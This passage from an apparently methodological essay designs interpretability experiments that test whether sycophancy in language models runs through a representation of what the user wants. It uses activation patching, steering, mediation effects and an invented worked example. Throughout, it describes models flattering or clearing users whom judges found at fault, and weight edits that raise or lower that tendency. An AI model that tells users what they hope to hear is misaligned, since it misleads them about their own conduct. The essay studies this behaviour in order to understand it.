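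In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël locates sycophancy in a single weight matrix. A matrix stretches some directions in its input more than others, and Noël changed how strongly one MLP matrix stretched its dominant directions. In ten of eleven open models, weakening these directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening them raised sycophancy by 18 points on prompts that otherwise gave no reason for it. The method failed on the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, and Noël says this failure was predicted from the structure of the model's weights.

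These results are evidence of control, although Noël describes them as causal mediation. Like the pruning experiment, which also weakened useful responses to reliable sources, this edit changes how the network processes every prompt, and it does not compare the matrix's responses with and without a cue. The directions a matrix stretches most are also likely to serve many purposes. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that weakening them aggressively produced trade-offs with other capabilities, although in one Gemma model the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

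These findings are compatible because two behaviours can have separate directions in a middle layer while depending on the same heads or weights. For mediation analysis, the relevant overlap is at the layer and tokens where the experimenter intervenes. None of these studies measured that overlap between a direction for the user's intent and directions for warmth or distress, so they neither establish nor rule out a cosine of 0.4 between intent and warmth.

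### What projecting out a rival concept can fix

If an experimenter has a direction for warmth, they can remove it from the intent direction:

i⊥ = i − (iᵀw)w.

With a cosine of 0.4, subtracting the warmth component from the intent direction i leaves i⊥ = i − 0.4w, which is at right angles to the warmth direction w. A step of i⊥/0.84 still raises the intent coordinate by one unit but leaves the warmth coordinate unchanged. The outcome now rises by 0.10, the correct effect of intent in the example, instead of 0.30.

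As a check, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise one at a time, after projecting out the directions for the other two. They could still change each behaviour selectively. The effect of steering towards sycophantic agreement therefore did not depend entirely on its overlap with genuine agreement or praise, at least as the removed directions represented those behaviours.

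The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the rival direction. Suppose the estimated warmth direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and its error is unrelated to intent. After projection, raising intent by one unit still raises warmth by 0.16 and the outcome by 0.18, and nearly half of the increase in the outcome comes through warmth.

Projection also doesn't remove the effect of an unmeasured rival. Suppose we add a distress direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with intent and is orthogonal to warmth, and that the outcome rises by 0.4 for each unit of distress. Even after projecting out a perfect warmth direction, raising intent by one unit raises the outcome by 0.24, of which 0.14 comes through distress. Distress would have contributed 0.12 without the projection, so removing warmth slightly increases the off-target effect of distress.

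Correcting for one known confounder may also fail to make a direction reliable in new settings. Lampinen and colleagues found that their factuality direction reversed when a prompt told the model it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers. They then retrained the probe to handle such prompts correctly, but its readings still reversed after the conversation about chakras.

Sometimes a rival representation, such as warmth, is part of the mechanism by which inferred intent affects sycophancy. If a network infers that its user wants reassurance and therefore adopts a warm tone in later layers, warmth carries some of the effect of intent. Holding warmth fixed in those layers would block this path, and the experimenter would underestimate how much of the cue's effect passes through inferred intent. Removing warmth from the intent direction at an earlier layer would not block the path.

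Distress is also hard to separate from intent, because being upset may be part of what people mean by wanting reassurance. Projecting distress out of the intent direction assigns the whole overlap to distress, while projecting intent out of the distress direction assigns it to intent. The geometry does not determine which is right, so the experimenter has to decide whether "seeks validation" should include distress before interpreting the effect of either direction.

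## Designing a stronger test

Once an experimenter has decided that "seeks validation" does not include distress, the next step is to write prompts in which the two vary separately. None of the experiments described so far both did this and reset the model's estimate of what its user wanted to the value it would have without the cue. The experiment proposed below would do both. It combines methods from interpretability research and statistics, and its data are invented.

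The experimenter should first write down the assumptions behind the conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who make causal claims about networks to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. They audited ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers relied on titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence about the full texts. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate otherwise unused pathways, and that the outcome measures the property of interest. Mediation analysis does not need the first assumption because it estimates the share of an effect that passes through one pathway, but it does need controls for the other two.

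### Varying what the user wants

The test needs a few hundred short stories in which the user did something that human judges agree was wrong, so that a reply clearing the user is excessive. Each story ends in one of two ways:

- "I'm hoping to hear that it was fine."
- "I'm hoping to hear whether it was fine."

The first ending contains the cue. The two endings differ by only one word, so their tokens align if the tokenizer encodes "that" and "whether" as one token each. The first ending is close to a request for comfort, so other stories should use subtler pairs, such as "I could use some peace of mind" and "I could use an outside view".

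The experimenter then writes eight versions of every story by combining each ending with a calm or distressed tone, and with or without the claim "I think I did the right thing". The stories cover several topics. In another pair of prompts, the user writes "My sister is hoping to hear that it was fine" or "My sister is hoping to hear whether it was fine", which changes the same word without changing what the user wants.

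*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) used a similar design to study how models track beliefs. Its pairs of prompts changed whether a belief diverged from reality, changed the correct answer, or changed both, while the task's other features stayed matched. It also repeated these contrasts with lists in Python code, which involve no beliefs. The prompts about the sister are a similar control, because a mechanism that responds equally to her wishes is not specific to the user.

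Closely matched prompts keep the interaction small, but they can hide parts of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in which name was repeated, none of the four induction heads ranked among the top 26 by natural indirect effect (NIE). One of the four ranked second when the comparison sentence repeated no name. Those heads respond to repetition, which both matched sentences contained. Similarly, comparing "that" with "whether" cannot reveal a component that responds whenever a user wants a verdict of any kind. The experimenter should therefore run a second comparison, in which a neutral sentence replaces the user's hope, and report it separately.

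### Fixing the representation in advance

The experimenter divides the stories into three sets, each with its own topics and cue wordings. They use the first set to find the intent direction, the second to choose the layer, and the third to measure effects.

To find the direction, the experimenter subtracts the activation for "whether" from the activation for "that" within each story, then averages the differences. Every distressed prompt has an equally distressed partner, so the distress in the wording cancels out. The network might still infer more distress from one ending than the other, so the direction has to pass a test on new stories. For example, the test could require that changing the user's intent moves the reading by one unit on average, while changing the tone, the claim or the sister's wishes moves it by less than 0.1. If tone moves it by 0.5, the experimenter should find a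 better direction before measuring any effect on flattery. If intent takes up several dimensions, the same procedure can use a small group of directions.

A direction with a selective reading can still have off-target effects, so the controls have to check for those separately.

### Choosing the layer and tokens

The layer should come after the network has inferred what the user wants but before it determines how to reply. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) suggests that choosing the layer where patching changes flattery most could select the wrong components. The study ranked attention heads by their effect on the output and by how consistently they represented a concept across prompt formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings barely overlapped.

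A better rule is to use the earliest layer at which the direction passes the reading test on the second set of stories, then measure effects at that layer on the third set. Reporting the best result from a search over layers would be misleading, because a search that includes the last layers will find high scores for almost any cue. In an appendix on activation patching, *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) took the highest mediation score for each prompt over all layers and several token positions, and these scores averaged 1.000 for Qwen, Phi, Llama and OLMo models. According to the paper, such a maximum shows that a strong route exists, not that every layer contributes equally.

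Since later tokens can retrieve information from earlier ones, the experimenter should replace the intent coordinate at every token from "that" or "whether" to the end of the prompt. The activations before this word are identical in the two runs, so they don't need replacing.

### Replies longer than one word

In a long reply, early words become input to later ones, and the replies in the two runs soon diverge. The experimenter can keep the tokens aligned by using the same reply in both runs. Each time the model adds a token after the cued prompt, the experimenter adds it after the uncued prompt too, then copies the intent coordinate from the uncued run into the cued run. Any change that the reply makes to what the network infers about the user remains in the copied value and counts towards the direct effect.

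Scoring stored replies, as in the Qwen experiment, is more precise than scoring freely written ones. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this method, called teacher forcing, to separate the effect of an intervention from the randomness of sampling. But teacher forcing cannot show how an effect builds up as the model writes. The main outcome should therefore be the share of freely written replies that clear the user, with scores on stored replies as a secondary measure. The experimenter can also measure the build-up by stopping the replacement after the first sentence and letting the model finish normally.

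### Four runs and their uncertainty

For each story, the experimenter generates 20 replies in each of the four combinations of prompt and intent coordinate, always taking the coordinate from the matched prompt. The experimenter then calculates the total effect, the NIE, the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction by subtraction. Stories where the cue makes no difference stay in the sample.

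Uncertainty should reflect the number of stories, because 20 replies to one story say little about how the model treats other stories. Suppose there are 100 test stories, the true NIE varies between them with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and random sampling adds a standard deviation of 68 points to the difference between two single replies. The standard error of the average NIE is then

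√(25²/100 + 68²/2,000) = 2.9 points.

Treating the 2,000 differences as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points, which is much too small. Without more stories, the standard error could not fall below 2.5 points, even with unlimited replies. The experimenter can resample whole stories, keeping all versions of a story together.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends stating exactly which inputs and interventions an average covers. The paper also provides confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers check the results during the experiment. Ordinary intervals are not valid if a researcher stops as soon as the result looks good.

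### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect if the explanation is right. It should pass only if its whole confidence interval lies within a range chosen beforehand, such as 5 points either side of zero. An interval from −20 to 20 includes zero but is also compatible with large effects.

One control changes the activation by the same amount along a random direction. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) made a similar comparison using attention heads. Disabling three heads that patching had identified as important lowered two Gemma 4 models' accuracy on abstract puzzles more than disabling three random heads did. By contrast, in *ChainSearch* (2026), steering the heads whose activations best separated good from bad reasoning had no consistent advantage over steering random heads, and neither the chosen direction nor its opposite was consistently better.

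Random directions can be too weak a control, because changes that no real prompt causes may have little effect on the network's output. The experimenter should also use the difference in activations between two ordinary prompts on different topics, scaled to the same length as the direction being tested.

The most important controls are for warmth and distress. The experimenter can push the activation along each of these directions and measure how much flattery changes. The experimenter can then reset the intent coordinate again, but restore warmth and distress to their values before the reset. If most of the NIE disappears, that portion came through warmth and distress. If the experimenter restores them only at the chosen layer, inferred intent can still make the reply warmer in later layers.

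Another control replaces everything at the layer except the intent coordinate. The replacement covers every token at which the runs differ, so this control produces Y(0, M(1)), which the four runs already include. Replacing the coordinate as well must reproduce the uncued run exactly, which is a useful check on the software.

The experimenter also needs outcomes that intent should not affect. Each prompt could include a factual question, such as how many days separate two dates in the story. If resetting intent makes the answer less accurate, the intervention is probably damaging the network's processing in general. As a positive control, the experimenter can ask the model what the user is hoping for. The answer should change when the intent coordinate does, although a model may not report its assumptions reliably.

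### When no matched prompt exists

When a real user writes three paragraphs about a divorce, there is no second version of the message that the same user wrote without wanting comfort. An editor could try to write one but might change much else, and M(0) would then depend on the editor's choices. Two other effects do not require an uncued value for each message.

The controlled direct effect is what the cue does when the experimenter holds the mediator at the same value m for everyone:

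CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)].

A developer might use the controlled direct effect to estimate how much a plea for comfort would still matter if the model always assumed that users wanted information. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, follow Pearl in recommending controlled effects for policy decisions and natural effects for understanding mechanisms.

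Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect. Suppose a plea raises flattery by 40 points if the model assumes the user wants comfort, and has no effect otherwise. The model assumes this about half of its users, with or without the plea, so the total effect is 20 points. If a developer makes the model assume that everyone wants information, the effect disappears, so the subtraction gives 20 points. But the plea never changed the assumption, so the assumption mediated none of its effect. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, gives a similar example and notes that this subtraction cannot distinguish mediation from interaction.

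The interventional indirect effect replaces each message's own mediator value with a random draw from similar messages:

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

G(1) is drawn from messages with the cue, and G(0) from messages without it. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, researchers originally used random draws partly because they could then estimate this effect even when the treatment changes a confounder. Patching already avoids that problem in a network, but random draws are still useful for messages without a matched partner.

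This effect describes groups of messages and has no meaning for an individual case, as *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains that the direct and indirect versions also may not add up to the ordinary total effect, because the random draw breaks the link between a case and its own mediator value.

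A more serious objection is that the interventional indirect effect can be positive even when the mediator carries no effect in any individual case. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of message that the experimenter has not distinguished.

| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Intent coordinate without the cue → with the cue | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Flattery with the cue, if the coordinate is 0 | 50% | 20% |
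| Flattery with the cue, if the coordinate is 1 | 50% | 80% |

As in the earlier example of two groups of readers, the cue changes the mediator only where the mediator has no effect, so the NIE is zero for every message. But half of the mediator values drawn at random from messages with the cue are 1. Using these draws raises flattery in kind B from 20% to 50%, and the average over both kinds by 15 points.

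Miles's counterexample has the same structure, with a confounder that the treatment changes, and the false effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 points. Miles quotes an earlier argument by VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen that such a false effect would occur only in "extremely unusual settings", where the treatment affects the mediator in one group and the mediator affects the outcome in a completely different group. Miles answers that ruling out these cases requires an extra assumption, and that one version of that assumption still allows the effect to have the wrong sign. With a language model, the experimenter can compare the natural and interventional effects on the matched stories. If they agree, the interventional effect is more credible for real messages, though it could still be wrong for messages unlike the stories.

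The experimenter may also want to estimate separate effects for intent, distress and warmth. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) divide a total effect among several concepts, plus a remainder for their interactions. They train networks in which the input can affect the output only through labelled concepts, so the direct effect is zero by design. An ordinary chatbot has no such restriction, so the experimenter would have to measure the direct effect too.

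### Testing a whole explanation

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a representation. Causal abstraction tests whether a network behaves like a simpler algorithm when researchers change corresponding parts of both. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates the idea with a small network built by hand to match an algorithm.

The method uses interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose the proposed algorithm is "clear the user of blame if they want validation, unless someone was injured". Copying the intent coordinate from a validation-seeking message should then make the model clear the user in a story about litter, but not in one about an injury. If the two messages have the same intent, copying the coordinate should change nothing, even if their topics differ. The test checks how intent combines with the rest of the message, which an average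 NIE cannot show.

A network rarely matches an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of interventions that produce the predicted result, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. This score needs a baseline, because if half of the predictions are that nothing will change, a patch with no effect will score 50%.

Researchers often train a mapping to find the representation that makes the predictions succeed, but a flexible mapping can succeed even in a model that has learned nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, trained mappings scored 100% on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights. These scores came from examples held out from the mapping's training, so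 testing on new examples does not remove the problem.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps, but not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a linear mapping in Pythia-1B through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural, even though English has no such rule. The mapping had combined a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated direction that changes the verb.

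The same thing could happen with intent. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers: a record of what the user wants, which the network never uses, and warmth, which controls flattery. The cue changes the activation from (−1, 3) to (1, 3), so it has no effect on the reply. But if a mapping selects the direction midway between the two numbers, resetting the cued activation to its uncued value along that direction gives (0, 2). Warmth falls from 3 to 2 and the model flatters less, so inferred intent appears to be responsible. Resetting the rest of the activation instead gives (0, 4), which makes the model flatter more. Such opposite effects are a warning sign, but some other, real effect of the cue could hide them. Restoring warmth to 3 after the reset removes the false effect in this example.

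*Parasite Features* describes two further checks. The researchers moved activations to many points in the space the mapping had found and recorded the output at each. For singular and plural verb agreement, which was a genuine case, ordinary prompts already lay in the region that produced their own output. In the false cases, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

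They also deleted a two-dimensional space that seemed to control carrying the one when Llama-3.1-8B added two-digit numbers. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same after random deletions. The model therefore hardly needed that space to add, although other components might have compensated for its loss.

For these reasons, the proposed experiment finds the intent direction from differences between prompts and never trains it to change flattery. If researchers do train a mapping, they should use the same procedure to search for an implausible cause of flattery, such as a representation of the user's pets. If that search also succeeds, then success with intent is little evidence that inferred intent mediates flattery.

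### A worked example

Suppose the experiment produces these results on 100 test stories. The outcome is the share of replies that clear a user whom human judges had found at fault.

| Run | Replies that clear the user |
|---|---|
| Without the cue, Y(0, M(0)) | 24% |
| With the cue, Y(1, M(1)) | 60% |
| With the cue, intent reset, Y(1, M(0)) | 36% |
| Without the cue, intent set to its cued value, Y(0, M(1)) | 40% |
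| With the cue, equal change along a topic direction | 59% |
| With the cue, intent reset, warmth and distress restored | 38% |

The effects, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals over stories, are:

- total effect: 60 − 24 = 36 (30 to 42)
- NIE: 60 − 36 = 24 (18 to 30)
- PIE: 40 − 24 = 16 (11 to 21)
- interaction: 24 − 16 = 8 (1 to 15)

Changing the activation along a topic direction lowers flattery by 1 point (−2 to 4), which is within the permitted range. Resetting intent while restoring warmth and distress still lowers it by 22 points (16 to 28). Resetting intent does not change the model's accuracy on the factual questions, and the prompts about the sister show no effect.

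These results would support the reassurance explanation for this model and these stories. With the cue, the model clears more users who were at fault, and two thirds of that increase (24 of 36 points) depends on a representation of what the user wants. The other 12 points are the direct effect, which might come from the model reacting to the cue's wording. Changing the representation alone produces less than half of the increase (16 of 36 points), so the representation has more influence when the rest of the network has also processed the cue.

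Suppose the last row of the table is 53% instead of 38%, and the rest is unchanged. The NIE is still 24 points, but resetting intent without disturbing warmth or distress lowers flattery by only 7 points (2 to 12). Most of the apparent effect of intent came through warmth and distress. The experimenter could attribute about a fifth of the total effect to intent as defined at the start, but not two thirds. If the experimenter saw this result and then broadened the definition of intent to include distress, that could justify the larger figure, but it would change the hypothesis.

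If resetting intent lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 91% to 74%, the model might clear fewer users simply because it no longer followed their stories. The researchers would then need a less disruptive intervention before they could estimate mediation.

The next table lists the main patterns the experiment could produce. "Near zero" means the whole confidence interval lies within the range chosen beforehand.

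| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Total effect near zero | The cue does not change flattery on average in these stories, though opposite effects may cancel |
| NIE and PIE both large, all controls pass | Inferred intent mediates part of the cue's effect, and the two figures show how far its share depends on the rest of the network |
| NIE large, PIE near zero, all controls pass | Inferred intent matters only in combination with something else that the cue changes |
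| PIE large, NIE near zero, all controls pass | Inferred intent can produce flattery, but another route replaces it when the cue is present |
| Total effect large, NIE and PIE near zero | This representation does not carry the effect, but another representation of intent might |
| Strong steering works, NIE and PIE near zero | The direction can control flattery, but it does not explain the effect of this cue |
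| NIE large, but near zero once warmth and distress are restored | The effect comes through warmth or distress, not through intent as defined |
| NIE large, but an equal change along a topic direction has a similar effect | The result is not specific to intent |
| NIE large, but accuracy on factual questions also falls | The intervention may have caused general damage, so the NIE is not evidence of mediation |
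| Natural effects near zero, interventional indirect effect large | The cue and the intent representation may each matter in different messages, with no mediation in any of them |
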